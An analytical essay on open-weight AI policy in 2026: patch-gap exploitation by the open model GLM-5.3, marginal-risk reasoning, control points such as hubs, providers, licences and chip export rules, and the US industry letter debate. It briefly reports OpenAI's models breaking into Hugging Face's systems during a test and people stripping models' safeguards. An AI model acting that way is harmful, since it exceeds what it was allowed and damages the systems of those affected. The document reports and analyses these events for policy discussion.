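That subtraction is a simplification. An attacker who gets past a hosted model's safeguards or steals somebody's access doesn't have to wait for a downloadable model. Developers also have their best models before they announce them, as Raschka points out, so a lab that shared one privately with defenders could give them more time. And an organisation doesn't repair everything at once. It can fix its most exposed systems within days and still have a forgotten server open a year later, which may be all an attacker needs.

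Meanwhile, the best closed models keep improving. By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, so defenders with access to them could look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. Defenders with the newest models keep this advantage as long as open models lag behind, but it doesn't help an organisation that is still installing last spring's patches.

### When the repair gives the flaw away

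The Firefox browser's source code is public, and its developers often publish a security fix there a few days or weeks before the update containing it reaches users. During that time, anyone can study the fix and work out what flaw it repairs. Turning that flaw into a usable attack used to take an expert.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that in a test by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a version of the attack that let an attacker copy files from a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

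Lambert points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Somebody still has to set up the page, get people to visit it and make use of what they steal. Even so, a capable open model is already available, so developers can no longer plan to repair newly discovered flaws before one is released. They have to get each repair to users before an attacker with $1,000 can turn the published fix into an exploit. Firefox's developers could shorten the period of risk by publishing the code and the update closer together, but the problem is harder for makers of software that customers update by hand.

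A company that puts off an update today becomes easier to attack as soon as the fix is public, and the cost of attacking it has fallen. This differs from the internet's slow repair, in which a website that put off HTTPS in 2005 did not become easier to attack when other sites adopted it.

### Compared with what?

None of this proves that publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 caused much extra harm. Criminals broke into computers before language models existed, and they can also misuse hosted models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what existing tools allow. Analysts using this method choose a specific threat, establish how serious it was without open models and how well existing defences handle it, then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They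 also assess how easily defenders could respond to the increase, and state their assumptions.

For hacking, the answer depends on which tools the model is compared with. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that, even without a model like Mythos, researchers could already find many of the flaws it was finding. An expert team with good software therefore gains relatively little from GLM-5.3, while a person with modest skills gains more because the model supplies expertise they would otherwise have to learn or hire. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the same worry about GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as comparable closed models.

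GLM-5.3 is less capable than hosted Claude or GPT models, but it gives attackers the privacy that worried Saxe. Nobody has measured how much that privacy matters to them.

GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building exploits. But now that GLM-5.3 is public, the next open model may seem to add little risk by comparison, and so may the one after that. If each developer measures marginal risk against the latest release, a large total increase can go unnoticed. Developers could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as April 2026.

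### Misuse and defence since the summer

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre saw nothing novel in them and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

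The rise began shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests that the release contributed but doesn't establish how much. The centre's account covers resold access as well as open models, and the automated tools were also improving. There had also been earlier cases. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, before the weights were out, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so that attack may not have involved an open-weight model.

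Anthropic's September threat report similarly argues that the danger from AI lies less in new exploits than in speed and scale throughout an attack, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. If so, the scores for building exploits measure only part of what an open model gives an attacker. A weaker model that can work through a thousand badly protected companies might do more damage than a stronger one that breaks into a single well-protected target.

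In October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people began calling the month Black October. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more attacks of a familiar kind, and he took the quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release as evidence. By the end of October he largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it", and he thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

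A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. Software makers can repair the flaws that researchers report, so a sudden increase could mean that defenders are working through a backlog. But it also gives attackers more flaws to try on anyone who is slow to update. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain.

Defenders have certainly gained something. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while Mythos Preview had no downloadable rival, and Z.ai's models added 2,436. These figures count flaws found, and the number fixed on users' machines is bound to be smaller. Z.ai also chose which flaws to list in its ledger.

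Hugging Face provides a less promotional example. In July, OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test that went wrong. When its staff tried to investigate, safeguards on leading American models blocked them, because questions about a break-in resemble those of someone planning one. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model whose weak safeguards were an advantage here, since a company under attack can't always wait for a hosted model's operator to approve it.

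So far, the evidence fits Lambert's expectation of acceleration better than the prediction of a disaster. If basic precautions would stop nearly all the attacks, letting a technology spread and adapting afterwards can still work for organisations that update quickly. It works badly for those that take six months to update, and open models have made that delay more dangerous than it was a year ago. Black October came only two months after the release, which is too soon to rule out something worse.

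This conclusion shouldn't be applied to biology. AISI says its results apply only to hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were right, so its test is weak evidence of how far open models lag in that field. Defenders would also need much longer to respond. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, while developing, manufacturing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer than any open-weight lag measured so far.

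## Who can still control open-weight models after release?

A developer can't recall a published model, but most people who use one still rely on other companies to find it, store it or run it. Governments regained much of their control over the internet by pressuring companies like these.

### How control returned to the internet

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described the method in *Internet Points of Control* (2003). His main example was a 2002 Pennsylvania law that let the state's attorney general order internet service providers to block child pornography. The people behind a website might be abroad or impossible to identify, but the providers were local companies that a court could fine. Unrelated websites often share an address, so providers that blocked whole addresses cut off more than a million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400. A federal court struck the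 law down in 2004.

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu described states using search engines and payment firms in much the same way. Google left Nazi sites out of its French and German results. In 2005, American officials persuaded the main card companies to stop handling payments for online cigarette sales. People could still reach a banned site by typing in its address, and smokers could still pay by posting a cheque. Goldsmith and Wu thought these gaps mattered little, because a government usually gets most of what it wants by making something inconvenient.

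Companies also gained control without any government asking them to. Mark Nottingham argued in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) that open technical standards can't prevent this, since one company can build a dominant service on top of a decentralised system. Anyone can still run an email server, for example, but blocking spam takes so much work that most people use one of a few large providers.

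These controls work because people keep returning to the same companies. A cigarette seller needs the card company for every sale, but someone who wants a model may need a hub only once, to download it.

| Control point | When a user depends on it | Can it stop a private copy that already works? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | During the download | No |
| Inference provider | With every request | No, but the user has to find hardware |
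| Licence | For as long as they use the model, in law | Only if the owner finds out and can enforce it |
| Cloud company | For as long as they rent its chips | Only a copy on its own machines |
| Chip supplier | When they buy hardware | No |
| Publisher of base models | Whenever they want a better model | No |

### Model hubs

A hub can delete a model, hide it from searches, or give it only to people who identify themselves. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, studies how hubs use these powers and describes models as one of the hardest things any platform has had to moderate. A model can contain objectionable material, as a video can, but it is also a general tool, and moderators can't tell from the file what somebody will do with it.

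One case is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned in 2022 on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and a copy remained available on another site.

The later case of Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, resembles the cigarette sales. Many Civitai users shared add-ons that produced pictures of real people, often without those people's consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all such add-ons, which removed them from the place where most people looked for them. But in July, the news site 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

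Moderators also have a great deal to check, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The hub could delete more models than it does, as it still hosts some that users have stripped of their safeguards. If it deleted them, a determined user could try a hub in another country.

### Inference providers

An inference provider has much the same control as the operator of a hosted model, because every request passes through its machines. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud service in January 2025, it added its own content filter. The filter was on by default, although customers could opt out, and it did not cover people who ran R1 at home.

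Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on a competition policy blog, argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. These companies meet both of Blumenthal and Clark's conditions for a control point, because the traffic reaches them and they can read it. But the competition that makes open models cheap also weakens this control. Sixteen companies sell DeepSeek-V3, so a customer refused by one can try the other 15. The R Street Institute asks whether restricting a single provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily.

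Providers have the most control over the most capable models, which are also the ones people worry about most. These models are large and hard to run independently. GLM-5.2, for example, needs a server with eight expensive chips, so most people who want to use it, including most petty criminals, have to go through a provider. Providers have less control over small models. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor them.

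That control weakens as models get cheaper to run. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A model that needs a provider today may run on a private machine in a few years, although newer models will have overtaken it by then.

If there were fewer providers, they could enforce rules more easily. The market for hosted models is already concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three companies handle about 88% of the API use in American businesses' finished products. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if the figure alarmed customers. If a few companies came to run most open models too, they could block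 more misuse, but a startup they disliked would have fewer other providers to use.

### Licences

Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that access to a model depends on technical design as well as licences. The operator of a hosted model hardly needs its licence, because it can refuse requests. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can rely only on the licence to control how people use them.

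When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence gave people and companies based in the European Union no right to use the versions that could interpret images. The files would still have worked there. A European bank would presumably have complied, since Meta could sue it and its own lawyers would object. Someone using the model for fraud had no reason to follow the licence, and Meta had no way of detecting the violation.

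A user who finds one licence inconvenient can also choose a model with a looser one. The MIT licence that covers GLM-5.2 requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so Z.ai has few terms to enforce.

Courts can sometimes act on grounds other than a model's licence. Gomes notes that companies that deploy modified models can be liable for them under the EU's revised product liability rules. Like Meta's licence, these rules work best against a business that can be found and has something to lose.

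### The chip rule of November 2026

Cloud companies and chip suppliers control the hardware that large models need. A cloud company can close a customer's account, and a chip supplier can refuse to sell. They may not know what the customer's software is doing, but they usually know how many chips the customer is getting, and large orders are hard to hide.

The US government has used this control against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to consider who will rent the chips. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Its announcement doesn't mention open weights.

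According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to advanced chips anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing provided to those companies' subsidiaries abroad, and chips that change hands or purpose after the original sale.

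Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this second requirement.

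The same rule deleted an export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of a wider set of controls, and the Trump administration had announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The US government now seems to be relying mainly on chip controls.

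### What the rule did to Moonshot

Moonshot, which publishes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The loss may be only partial, because the rule allows for licences.

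The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that some releases have already been delayed, including Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The rule was only a week old at the time, so it can't fully explain the delays, even if some data centres had acted early. The article also attributes them to OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder to train other models on their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes pressure from both the government and American competitors, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

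Releasing open models less often would give defenders more time. Suppose an open model is four months behind the closed frontier at release, and its successor appears six months later with the same lag. If nobody else releases a better open model in between, the best one available is ten months behind just before the successor arrives, and seven months behind on average. With 12 months between releases, the average rises to ten months. Those three extra months would be enough for some organisations that would otherwise have missed the deadline set by GLM-5.3.

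That gain depends on other publishers not releasing similar models in their place. American companies don't face this rule. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's downloadable Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in general ability when it came out.

Chinese developers can also look for other chips. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes. Developers can use larger numbers of weaker chips or buy from Chinese manufacturers. All of this takes money and time, so the rule can slow a developer down without stopping it. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI.

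### Enough chips to run a model, too few to train one

The rule sets its threshold in total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H200s.

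Saxe's hypothetical criminals, running GLM-5.2 on eight H200 chips in a warehouse, would reach about 1% of that threshold. The rule wouldn't apply even if they were a Chinese company renting the chips from a data centre abroad, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers took the total over the threshold. The roughly $50 attacks on filtered models needed only one chip.

A company just under the threshold, with 760 chips, would have about 6.7 million chip-hours a year for training. DeepSeek reported needing about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, so the company could repeat that run in about five months. But if training a leading model takes $200 million worth of computing at $2 per chip-hour, the company would need about 15 years.

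A developer might try to evade the threshold by splitting its computing among several data centres that each stay under it. But the rule adds together "linked" sites, which are connected so that they share work as one system. This makes evasion harder for training than for running a model, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, while separate copies of a finished model can answer different customers without being connected.

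*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes the same difference in terms of cost. Training a base model is a large, occasional investment that takes millions of chip-hours, while running it is a continuing expense that grows with use. Cloud companies such as Amazon make separate chips for training and running models. Hardware controls can therefore do much more to limit the training of new models than the use of models already released.

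Further training of a published model falls somewhere in between. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 this way but hasn't said how much computing power it used. If others could do the same with a few hundred chips, a limit aimed at new base models would do little to stop them from making published models more dangerous.

### Who publishes the next base model?

People who build on open-weight models need someone to keep publishing better ones, and few companies can afford to. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese.

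Governments also depend on these companies. In June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, which it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional projects based wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. It also warns that projects built on Meta's models may have to look for other models, quoting an assessment that one of them "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

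A company can stop releasing open-weight models at any time, and its government can make that decision for it. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against giving that statement too much weight, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

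Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a compromise in which developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models for a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Beijing has reasons not to end open releases altogether. According to Cheung and Wang, these releases help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

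On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed new limits on technology exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26, and quotes the official explanation that this was routine management. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) counts 23 technologies related to AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of tools for finding software vulnerabilities and ban exports of tools for generating malicious code. Under a strict reading, these rules might cover a successor to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find software flaws.

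The Chinese draft covers restricted models that run on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the same models through an API as long as a Chinese company kept control of them. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which cut foreigners off from two hosted models.

Six days after the draft proposal, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the government was still allowing open releases, but it wanted developers to register first. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear it can stop these releases, but isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* similarly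 treats the draft proposal as a potential shift in a long-standing policy.

Even a complete ban would not affect existing copies, including those of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published seven weeks before the proposal. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy of a model can use it on its own terms, but that copy will gradually fall behind newer models.

Lawfare compares the spread of Chinese open-weight models to China's earlier sales of telecoms equipment. Ethiopia accepted cheap equipment from a Chinese supplier, then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power. Free weights likewise get a country started, but it still needs everything else that makes them useful. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

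Changing models is much easier than replacing a telephone network. Vercel's customers do it every few weeks. A country that keeps its own data and software separate from the model can switch publishers if another offers a good enough model. But the country would still be in trouble if Chinese developers stopped publishing and American ones chose not to replace them.

Public money could provide a fallback. Garrido-Merchán cites the BigScience workshop, in which researchers used publicly funded supercomputers to train openly licensed language models. A similar project today could keep a basic model available to everyone, but matching the most advanced models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the next generation would need more funding.

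### Putting the control inside the chip

None of these control points affects someone who already has both the weights and the hardware. Gomes wants to build controls into the chips to control these users too. A chip could produce a tamper-resistant record of what it has run, a process called attestation, and block very large jobs without one. It could also check its location and stop working if someone smuggled it into a forbidden country. Developers could then publish weights widely, because the safeguards would be in the hardware everyone needs to run them.

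The proposal faces practical problems, some of which Gomes acknowledges. Millions of existing chips lack such controls and will work for years. A limit on large jobs would affect training much more than private use, since eight chips are enough to run a powerful model. Stopping misuse on a small server would require the chip to distinguish defensive work from an attack, which even the operators of hosted models find difficult.

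The more serious objection is that such chips would give enormous power to whoever set their rules. Computing is already concentrated in a few countries. According to Epoch AI data that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China has about 15%. Another study he cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the right kind of chips. A government that could switch off a criminal group's chips abroad could also switch off a foreign hospital's during a trade dispute. An order might also affect people it wasn't aimed at, as happened with the Fable 5 shutdown.

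Governments could also misuse AI models. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, in which case it wouldn't matter whether anyone published weights. Chip controls run by a single government wouldn't stop that government from misusing models itself.

Gomes therefore proposes an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would drive people to informal channels. His evidence includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that bans can work badly inside a company, but those employees were using publicly available tools, and people who can't get chips have fewer workarounds.

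An international agency might be fairer than one country's export office, but it would still need the power to refuse permission to run a model. An organisation that had downloaded a model so that nobody could switch it off would therefore depend on permission again.

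## What happened when governments tried to restrict open weights?

The US government has considered restricting published weights several times since 2023, but has mostly restricted other things instead. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models that anyone can download. After collecting public comments, the department reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, watch for warning signs chosen in advance, and restrict a class of models only if the evidence justified it.

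Monitoring works best when a product's maker can withdraw it. With published weights, the evidence may arrive after copies have spread, and the government can then use it only to decide about later models.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, more than any downloadable model had used at the time. But it exempted published weights, because officials judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something as good. Each better open release therefore reduced the number of closed models the rule could control.

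Gomes compares this to trying to "restrict access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online". If anything, this understates the problem, because someone who has the weights has the finished product. Gomes writes that law firms and analysts noticed the exemption immediately, but that nobody found a workable way to close it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The main complaint was about chips, which the rule also covered. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, calling the chip controls "a failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales.

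### Kimi K3 and four abandoned plans

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by an industry research firm, put its price at roughly half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third of Fable 5's. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering limits on Chinese models. According to its unnamed sources, the administration had already considered four plans in 2025:

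- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
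- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains to act against the models.

Officials who worried that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four attempts. Some of those officials had since left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in Kimi K3.

The administration publicly complained about how Moonshot had built the model. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, but objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that did this. RedMonk called the accusations unsubstantiated.

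### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, Huang posted a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on X. Its 25 original signers included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and RedMonk counted 235 companies by the end of the week. The letter does not mention China, although the dispute was about Chinese models.

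The signers credit open-source software with supporting most of the internet. They argue that open weights similarly let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Competition would then spread to chips, cloud services and applications, they say, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

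They conceded that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed prohibition because defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' models. They also argued that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, since each is a single point of failure and may have faults that outsiders can't detect. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They wanted targeted legal action against unlawful extraction from closed models, without broad limits on distillation.

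Hugging Face's experience that month supports the point about defenders, since its staff needed an open model to investigate a break-in. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because fixing a model doesn't protect people from someone who chooses to use the flawed copy.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

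Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He also worries that people will misuse powerful models to carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would address neither problem, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

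He asked for three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. Amodei thinks China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Amodei doesn't think it could put China ahead, but says it could bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier.
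- **Mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.** Developers would have to test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei accepted many of the letter's claims about access and competition, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

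Critics weren't persuaded. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Techdirt accused the company of wanting to ban everything that made those models good. On chips and distillation, whether the accusation is fair depends on how much Chinese developers rely on them. On testing, it has some force even if every developer faces the same test, because a company whose hosted model fails can add filters and try again. Someone who publishes weights can't count on users keeping those filters, so the model itself has to be safe enough. Some open models would therefore fail where equally capable hosted ones passed, but if the danger is real, that difference is a reason to have the test.

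### Who would gain?

Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when more organisations run their own. Its planned purchase of Hugging Face, which O'Shei (2026) priced at $12.9 billion in *NVIDIA replaces Jensen Huang as export scrutiny mounts*, gives it a more direct interest. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, most of the letter's large supporters have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services, and many other signers want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Startups and their investors benefit from paying less for AI.

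Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic would gain from a ban on cheap competitors. His three alternatives would also help Anthropic, because they would slow Chinese developers or add to their costs. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of asking the government to eliminate their competition. An unnamed source told Axios that such labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, and nobody has published evidence that would settle whether the closed labs have sought a ban.

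OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position. Truth on the Market reported that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had recently called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. A few days later, OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights. It sells closed models and has also published the open-weight gpt-oss, so it has something to gain either way.

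Reflection signed the letter even though it is an American developer of open-weight models, the group that would gain most from a ban covering only Chinese ones. A company's commercial interest therefore doesn't fully predict its position, nor does it show whether the company's argument is right.

### What Washington had decided by December

In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for letting the government review companies' closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could give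 Chinese companies a boost that officials probably didn't want.

Adding Chinese firms to the Entity List had looked like the most likely next step. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, an official described talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. That same month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October no firms had been listed in response to the distillation charges, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive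 policy on distillation.

Zhou describes a patchwork of other measures, including bans on government purchases and support for American open models. Companies also acted on their own. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, because distillers had used such edits to extract its reasoning. Such a restriction can also hinder honest researchers, who sometimes need to change a model's reasoning to study it. In November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips but did not restrict published weights.

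On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies were choosing Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. Their recommendations come under five headings, which include building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, and punishing illicit extraction, but none of the headings is a general ban.

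The question was still open on December 2, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What could a ban reach?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on who has to obey the ban. A government can forbid many different things, but each prohibition leaves some users unaffected.

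| What the government forbids | Who has to obey | Who can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers within its jurisdiction | Foreign developers, and anyone with an existing copy |
| Exporting to a listed developer | Companies that supply it with goods or technology | People who only download its models |
| Hosting without a security guarantee | Cloud companies and inference providers | Users of foreign providers or private machines |
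| Buying for government use | Public bodies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
| Using a model in business | Companies that know which models they run | Criminals, and companies that use a renamed copy unknowingly |
| Possessing a copy | Everyone in the country | Anyone the authorities don't catch |

The Entity List is a weaker tool than the debate implied. It controls what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it. Axios wrote that listing a company would effectively cut off American access to its models, but Z.ai, which the House report calls by its older name, Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2, and NVIDIA still offered the model on its own site. A listing may still deter cautious customers, and it makes it harder for the developer to buy chips.

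To enforce a rule against using a model, authorities would need a way to recognise it. They could publish the checksum of a banned file, and a hub could automatically reject any upload that matched. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so ordinary fine-tuning or compression would get the model past the check even if nobody meant to evade it. The House committees warn that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

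They compare this to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called the equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model can be cheaper to replace than a radio on a mobile phone mast, but harder to find. A company that knows it is running Kimi may be able to switch in weeks, but one that bought a chatbot from a supplier may not know that the chatbot runs on Kimi.

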